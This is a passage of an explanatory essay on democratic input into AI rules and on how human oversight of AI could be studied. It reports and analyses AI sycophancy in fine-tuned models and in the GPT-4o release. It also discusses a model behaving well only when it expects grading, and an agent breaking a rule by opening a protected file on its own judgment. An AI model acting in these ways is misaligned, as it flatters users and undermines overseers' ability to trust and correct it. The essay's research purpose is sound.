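The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of about 0.72, so a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group, or 85% if both groups supported it equally.

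*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because either of the two groups could block a statement. But a minority that is small or scattered across both groups could not. If 5% of each group strongly opposed a principle and everyone else accepted it, the principle would score about 0.9 and pass easily.

About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and raters who talked to them noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the public constitution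 showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These were research models, and the comparison model used the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude. The trial shows that a company can train a working model on principles from the public. It doesn't show how closely the model followed those principles, because the researchers had no direct way to measure that. *C3AI* (2025) described the question as still uninvestigated.

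### Interviews about what matters

Some of the statements people agreed on were too vague to guide a model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" as examples. They doubt that a vote for such a statement reveals what the voter values, and they tried to learn this through interviews instead.

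The 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and a user asking about the weapons used in the January 6th riot at the US Capitol. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" that the person could edit. One card might be about helping the girl make her own decision, and another about helping her find people with more life experience.

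GPT-4 next wrote short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value ranks higher when it is judged wiser than other values, especially if those values rank highly themselves.

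Some 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even though it might have lost to others. On the abortion question, the value most common among women who had faced the decision themselves rose towards the top as more people took part, but it slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This suggests the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though the evidence covers only one value on one question.

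GPT-4's part in the process is harder to assess because it wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also left out the cases where no balancing value could reconcile a conflict, about 4% of the total, and these may be the disagreements that most need a decision. An OpenAI programme on democratic input supported the work, which produced the graph but left training a model on it for later.

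### An AI that drafts common ground

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps people agree on a joint statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the most successful statements. Members ranked them and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a new set of statements.

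To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered them a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were trained amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. In the wider experiments, groups were less divided after using the machine, while groups that only exchanged opinions were not. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample gave similar results.

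The machine used a different voting rule from RLHF's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the system, describes the rule as ranked-choice voting and gives the Schulze method as an example. If one option beats every other head to head, that method always elects it, so it would choose A in the example above, where a reward model would choose B. The essay also reports that the machine's first drafts weighted the majority and minority in proportion to their size, but that its revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share. Outside judges saw no difference in how often the machine and the human mediators included minority views.

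The trial produced statements about British public policy, so it gave Google DeepMind no principles to adopt for its assistants. A company could use the same procedure to draft such principles, but would first have to show that it works for much larger groups and for people who disagree more strongly.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI used public input to change its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot answers on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

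To compare people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion, because earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the Spec.

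Researchers and AI systems then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some for the next version of the Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to adopt proposals to change the most basic rules. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

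This makes the trial's practical effect clearer than that of the other three, but it also shows how much depended on OpenAI, which chose the prompts, translated rankings into rules and decided which rules to accept. The company had some good reasons for making the final decisions itself. Its reviewers considered what would happen if a campaign could send millions of political messages, which someone judging one message at a time may not consider.

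### From opinions to considered values

None of these methods can establish what people would want after careful thought. In the PRISM study, the qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to those that mattered when they chose between answers. The researchers think the study's design may partly explain the weak relationship. Still, a developer who trained a model on the survey would probably get a different assistant from one who used the conversations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a stable preference is a poor substitute for a value.

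People also find it easier to approve of principles one by one than to choose between them. Participants in Anthropic's trial could support both free speech and protection from offensive content without saying which should come first. Huang, Liao and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. OpenAI's participants judged answers in isolation, for instance rating erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety.

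Discussion might bring people closer to their considered views, and participants in the Habermas Machine trials did change their opinions. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI had caused the shifts. But people can converge because they have heard better arguments or because a fluent summary makes agreement comfortable, and a survey taken right after the discussion can't show which happened. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic discussion, but participants in these trials wrote to a machine instead of talking to each other.

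### Who chooses the rule

Much of this work is technical. Mathematicians can prove what a voting rule does, and engineers can offer raters a wider range of answers, build a different rule into training and test whether the model follows the result. But mathematics can't settle whether A or B should win, because that depends on whether it matters more that a majority gets its way or that nobody gets their last choice. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could use rules ranging from one that counted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Switching between these rules takes little programming, but choosing one means deciding whose objections matter most.

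The same is true of choices that look like routine research design. Anthropic's team decided that the relevant public was American adults who had heard of generative AI, and that the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" was irrelevant because the model could not do it. These decisions were reasonable, and the researchers disclosed many of them so that others could challenge them. A different public or cut-off would have changed the constitution, even with the same training method and model.

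Choosing the rule is therefore a political matter, even when an engineer does it by leaving a default setting unchanged. Societies have ways to make such choices. The essay on AI mediation describes how American patients, doctors and advocates spent 20 years working out the formula that decides who receives a donated kidney. The final version weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patients' groups praised it. An AI company's rules change much faster. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update nine months after the first version.

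## What a human-centred alignment programme would include

However a company settles the rules for its model, it still relies on people to choose the training data, compare answers, audit finished systems and monitor agents at work. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers have hardly examined the judgements people make at these stages.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to other people. An accountant who cheats a client, for example, can lose their licence. AI agents have no such restraints. They act faster, on a larger scale and less visibly than people do, and an agent that solves an expert's problem may then fail in a way nobody expected. Safety therefore depends more on human supervision. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that alignment is "largely, a human problem", and that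 the main task is to keep supervision reliable as AI systems produce more work, and harder work, than people can check.

The argument doesn't justify the word "largely" because, like Irving and Askell's, it doesn't show that human errors outweigh those on the machine's side. The paper's list of five bottlenecks in human supervision is more useful, because researchers can test each one. UK AISI's cognitive science agenda suggests many of the questions. So does *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop plan by some of the same researchers for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting.

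### Judgements that shift with the question

One bottleneck is biased and context-sensitive judgement. Adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer. For example, a rater torn between a brief answer and a thorough one may come to prefer the thorough one after seeing a third that is thorough but badly organised. A standard reward model can't represent this, because it gives each answer a single score regardless of which other answers the rater saw. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave such effects many chances to occur. The workshop's organisers say researchers have rarely applied the psychology of these distortions to judgements of open-ended text.

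Researchers could test whether showing raters a third answer affects a reward model trained on their choices between the other two. They would show the same pairs of answers to two random groups of raters, adding a third answer for one group, and fit a reward model to each group's choices between the original two. They would then count how often the two models rank new pairs differently. If this happens no more often than it does for two models fitted to random halves of the same data, developers can ignore this bias.

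UK AISI also asks whether developers should give more weight to confident judgements. If raters err independently, the best weight for one who is right with probability $p$ is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one rater of the first kind outvotes five of the second. This works only if raters' confidence reflects their accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and on such questions the weighting would make a pooled verdict worse. A trial should therefore compare weighted and unweighted votes on questions with known answers, and report separate results for the questions most raters get wrong. If weighting does more harm on those questions than good on the others, developers should drop it.

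### Values that people dispute

Plural and contested values are another bottleneck, and even one person may apply two standards. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) builds on studies showing that people don't always judge humans and AI systems the same way. Someone who thinks a doctor should break a confidence to protect a third party might not want a chatbot to do it. "Act as a good person would" and "act as people want an AI to act" can therefore be different targets, and a developer writing instructions for raters may choose between them without noticing.

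UK AISI wants to know whether raters should discuss their preferences before they rate. Researchers can check whether discussion made people more accurate on a factual question, but a contested question has no agreed answer, so they would need a different measure. They could form several groups with the same mix of views and ask each group to agree on how an assistant should handle, for example, a teenager's questions about contraception. A month later, each member would judge new cases alone.

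If discussion brings out considered values, members should still apply their group's rule later, including those who argued against it, and similar groups should have reached similar rules. If people have gone back to their old views, or similar groups reached very different rules, the agreement was temporary or accidental, and developers would have little reason to prefer it to a simple vote.

### Attention and time

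Even if everybody agreed, reviewers could check only so many actions and stay attentive for only so long. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer can check 200 carefully, the company needs fifty reviewers to see everything. Nearly everything they see will be fine, and UK AISI points out that this makes it hard to keep paying attention. Researchers could plant faults in one item in ten for some reviewers and one in two hundred for others, then compare the share of faults each group catches. If the shares are the same, the only problem is volume, which more staff or automatic filters could solve.

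Giving raters more time to reflect means collecting fewer judgements. Suppose that in ten hours, raters can make either 600 one-minute judgements that are right 70% of the time or 120 five-minute judgements that are right 80% of the time. A developer with 120 questions could get five quick judgements on each, and if raters erred independently, the majority would be right 84% of the time, more often than the slower judgements. But if one question in five misled most people, as in the earlier example of a shared error, the quick majority would be right only 79% of the time.

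Some questions also deserve more of a rater's time than others. UK AISI notes that people should decide quickly on very easy choices, and also on very hard ones, where more thought may not help. Researchers can test whether raters do this without developing a new theory. They can randomly vary how much time raters get and measure which kinds of question they get right more often when they have longer. If extra time helps about equally on every kind of question, teaching raters how to divide their time won't improve their answers.

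### What would have happened otherwise

Supervisors must also compare what an AI did with what would have happened otherwise. Voudouris and colleagues identify limited counterfactual reasoning as a bottleneck here. If an agent cancels a software update and the company's website runs smoothly all weekend, the agent may have prevented a crash, or it may have left a security hole open for no reason. A rater sees the same quiet weekend in both cases, and if raters reward that outcome, the agent will learn to put off updates.

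In a simulation, researchers can rerun the weekend with the update installed. They could show some raters only what happened and others both versions, then measure how closely each group's ratings match the true difference between the versions. If raters who saw one version do as well as those who saw both, seeing only one isn't a bottleneck for that kind of task.

Outside a simulation, an AI would have to describe the alternative, and its description could be wrong. A second experiment should therefore include some false descriptions. If raters believe those as readily as the true ones, this kind of help could make supervision worse.

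### Work beyond the rater's expertise

Expertise-limited verification is the most familiar of the five. UK AISI gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading a program whether it will run. Its alignment team describes a test called sandwiching, in which a person with a model's help tries to match someone with more expertise. A natural measure is the share of the gap in accuracy that the help closes:

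$$\frac{\text{aided non-experts}-\text{unaided non-experts}}{\text{experts}-\text{unaided non-experts}}$$

If help raises non-experts' scores from 60% to 72% and experts score 90%, it has closed 40% of the gap. But if the AI alone scores 75%, the developer does not yet gain anything by asking the non-experts. The result would count against the approach if people improved only where the AI was already right, as largely happened in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

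Non-experts can sometimes judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone or confidence. UK AISI asks whether AI models produce comparable signals, perhaps in their internal activity. Researchers should test any such signal before and after training a model to win the approval of raters who use it. If the signal no longer predicts accuracy after that training, developers can use it to check a model but shouldn't train on it.

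A much easier measure is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that this led people to adopt less of an AI's bias. But Recchia and colleagues' overconfident participants already knew that the AI made mistakes, so a warning is unlikely to be enough.

### Effects over months, and the right to decide

The five bottlenecks concern how well people supervise AI. They leave out how AI affects people over time, though the workshop's organisers made that one of their four main questions. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *PRISM-X* why the programme should include it. Two years after the PRISM survey, they invited 530 of its participants to talk to four models without knowing which was which. These included an ordinary Llama model and two versions fine-tuned on the participants' earlier ratings.

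After the opening answers, people chose the fine-tuned model adapted to them 32% of the time and the one trained on everybody's ratings 28% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary model. According to AI graders, the fine-tuned models were more sycophantic and tried harder to form a relationship with the user. Each extra point of sycophancy, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about two more points out of 100 in people's ratings, after controlling for answer length. The sessions lasted less than an hour on average, so the experiment couldn't show whether these traits harmed anyone.

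Reassuringly, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, even though daily use of AI among them had risen from 5% to 32%. However, the researchers showed people their own words before asking, which makes it easy to agree. A stronger study would randomly assign people to differently trained assistants for six months, then ask them some weeks later how often they saw friends and how they had handled recent disagreements. If people's ratings from the first week predicted these outcomes well, developers could keep training on quick ratings and avoid the expense of longer studies.

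The list also leaves out who has the right to decide. It treats contested values as an obstacle to good supervision. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to give people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept the results. A surveillance system can work perfectly and suit the government that runs it, but still be unacceptable to the people it monitors. Measuring raters' judgements better would not make the system acceptable to those people.

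Many democratic laws would also fail this demanding standard. But people who lose a vote on a law can usually campaign, go to court and vote again. The public-input trials offered nothing comparable, so a full programme would need a way for people to appeal against an AI company's rules, as well as experiments on how to write those rules.

### Approximating an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses findings from moral psychology to propose a way for AI to handle such conflicts. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act as they would agree to act under fair conditions. Negotiating with everyone is usually impractical, so people take shortcuts. They follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everybody did the same, or imagine what the others would say, which psychologists call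 virtual bargaining. Levine and colleagues want an AI to choose among these methods, or consult the people affected, depending on the stakes and the resources each method requires.

They offer one way to formalise this. Let $\Delta u_i(x)$ be how much person $i$ gains from an arrangement $x$, compared with no cooperation. The AI picks the method $m$, leading to the arrangement $x_m$, that maximises the expected value of

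$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)\;-\;C(m,x_m)$$

where $C$ is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that share them out. Two people who gain 5 each score 25, while gains of 9 and 1 score only 9. The product makes sense only when nobody loses, because two losses would multiply to a positive number.

Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm, and a New Year's Eve party where all the affected neighbours are present and have agreed to the noise. Suppose instead that the neighbours haven't been asked yet, and the host wants an AI that controls the speakers to play music until 1 am. If everyone is happy with the music, the host gains 4 and each of two neighbours gains 2 (these numbers are invented), and multiplying the three gains gives 16. The AI estimates a 90% chance that everyone will be happy. If it plays the music and somebody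 minds, the result counts as −40.

| Method | Cost | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule and stop at 10 pm | 0 | 0 |
| Imagine the neighbours' views, then play | 0.5 | 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 40 − 0.5 = 9.9 |
| Message the neighbours, and play only if both agree | 2 | 0.9 × 16 − 2 = 12.4 |

The AI should send the messages. On an ordinary Tuesday the neighbours would gain nothing from the noise, so the AI should follow the rule and bother nobody. But on New Year's Eve, if it were 99% sure they would agree, imagining their views would score higher than asking them, 14.9 to 13.8. Many people would object, because imagined agreement isn't consent. The answer also depends on the units. Doubling the scale on which everyone measures their gains and burdens multiplies the product by eight but the burden by only two, so a developer has to choose how to weigh one against the other, and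 that choice affects how often the AI asks.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In half of them, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule, for instance by opening a protected file whose owner it couldn't reach. Models told to follow rules used little computing but did badly on these cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most text. Models told to choose a method first were slightly less accurate than those that simulated a negotiation, but used less computing.

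The researchers wrote the cases themselves and took the contractualist solution as the right answer, so the scores show that models can follow the method, but not that the owner of the file would have been satisfied. Microsoft's draft code takes the opposite approach and requires models to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The obvious next study would compare the agreements a model imagines with those real groups reach on the same cases. If the two often differ when the stakes are high, an AI should rely on imagined agreements only in minor matters.

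Developers would also have to train their models to reason this way. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models could reason with a closely related theory when told to, but otherwise defaulted to other moral frameworks. The training may be worth the effort, because *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which people tended to place more trust in humans and robots that reasoned in contractualist terms.

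### The researchers' own biases

AI developers, researchers and policymakers can make errors of judgement, just as raters can. *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) discusses how cognitive biases could distort decisions in AI development, safety and governance. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o is a possible example, since the company gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' unease. According to UK AISI, researchers across the field drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to study, because it is hard to tell which problems matter most. Research on raters has the same weakness, since short tasks with known answers are by far the easiest to run.

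Roy-Stang and Davies distinguish remedies that individuals can apply from those that organisations can build into how they make decisions. Before an experiment, a researcher might write down which result would change their mind. An organisation can go further by running the kind of blind test UK AISI proposes. One team trains a bad goal into a model, and a second team applies its alignment method without knowing how the first team did it. The score is how much of the bad behaviour remains. This makes it harder for the second team to overrate its own work, although the first team may not think of the faults that would arise naturally.

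### Slow studies and fast releases

Studies of people are slow compared with how quickly AI models become outdated. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings in 2023, tested the resulting models in September 2025 and published in 2026, by which time the small Llama model they had trained was far behind the best models. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, by then chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. On that timetable, a five-year programme would finish too late.

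This is a good reason to begin with the quick experiments. Within weeks, researchers can test the effects of a third answer, rare faults or confidence weighting, and the findings should still apply after any one model is replaced because they concern the raters. The objection applies much more to the six-month trial of assistants.

Developers can also reduce the number of human ratings they need. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an AI rate every output and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the AI is worse at predicting them. In the simplest version, suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People check 400 of them and approve 70%, while the AI approves 81% of the same 400. Subtracting the 11-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 69% for the full set. This saves a great deal of time, but it treats people's ratings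 as correct, so it can't correct errors that people share.

### Findings that may not carry over

Results from today's models and tasks could also mislead. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, and so hide the ways those methods fail. Theory might help predict which results will carry over to future models and tasks, but there is little of it. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop most often named a lack of theory about how people and AI interact as the barrier to progress.

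UK AISI proposes building a theoretical argument for why a method should keep working on harder tasks, and testing the argument's assumptions now. For example, its researchers would assume that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, rather than that human errors are random. They would then design debates that check whether reversing that many answers could change the conclusion. Suppose a verdict rests on 100 human answers and people may be wrong on 2% of them. The verdict stands if reversing any two answers would not change it, but if it depends on a single answer, it is reported as uncertain.

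Experiments on people would then only need to estimate the fraction. That is still difficult, because in a world like Irving's Adversaria an estimate from ordinary questions would be too low.

### Simulated participants

Researchers might not need human participants if AI models can predict how people respond. The best evidence that they can comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in which Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments that had involved 119,330 people. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation held for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended.

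But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in an article on the study. That matters for planning, since an experiment needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half the size. Training on real responses helps. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million of these responses and improved its match with people's answers by 36% in experiments it had not seen (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). Using a larger model does not reliably help, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026).

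Most of those experiments were not about judging AI, but Kirk and colleagues tested that case. They had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's profile, and talk to the same four models. As a group, the simulated users ranked the models in the same order as the real ones, but individually they were much less accurate.

| | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
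| Picked the person's own top-ranked model (chance is 25%) | 69%, judged from the same person's ratings | 32% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24% | 45% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 29% | 7% |

When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and each reinforced the other. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became slightly less sycophantic. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss the spiral that a study of sycophancy should look for.

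Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model, with simple instructions, so better simulations are surely possible, but researchers would still have to check them against people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) concludes that making simulated answers resemble human ones is useful for exploring ideas, but usually lacks the statistical guarantees needed to confirm them. Researchers could sensibly try twenty versions of the raters' instructions on simulated raters, then test the best three on real raters.

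### Holding an aim

The last objection, which is largely correct, is that none of these measures makes a model adopt the aims its developers intend. Developers could remove every bottleneck on the list and still train a model that behaves well only when it predicts that it will be graded. Mitchell and colleagues answer a related claim, that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary, by pointing out that nobody has yet shown the capabilities this would require. That is a good reason to keep overseers, but it doesn't show that studying them gives developers any more control over what a model learns.

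UK AISI's plan for showing that debate has produced a trustworthy AI makes the division of labour fairly clear. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The system will behave similarly after release.
- It is safe enough for the system to be right most of the time.

Studies of human judgement bear mainly on the second claim, that the judges are right. They can't establish that training worked or that the system's behaviour will last. But if the judges are wrong, successful training makes matters worse, because the system will have become very good at winning their approval.
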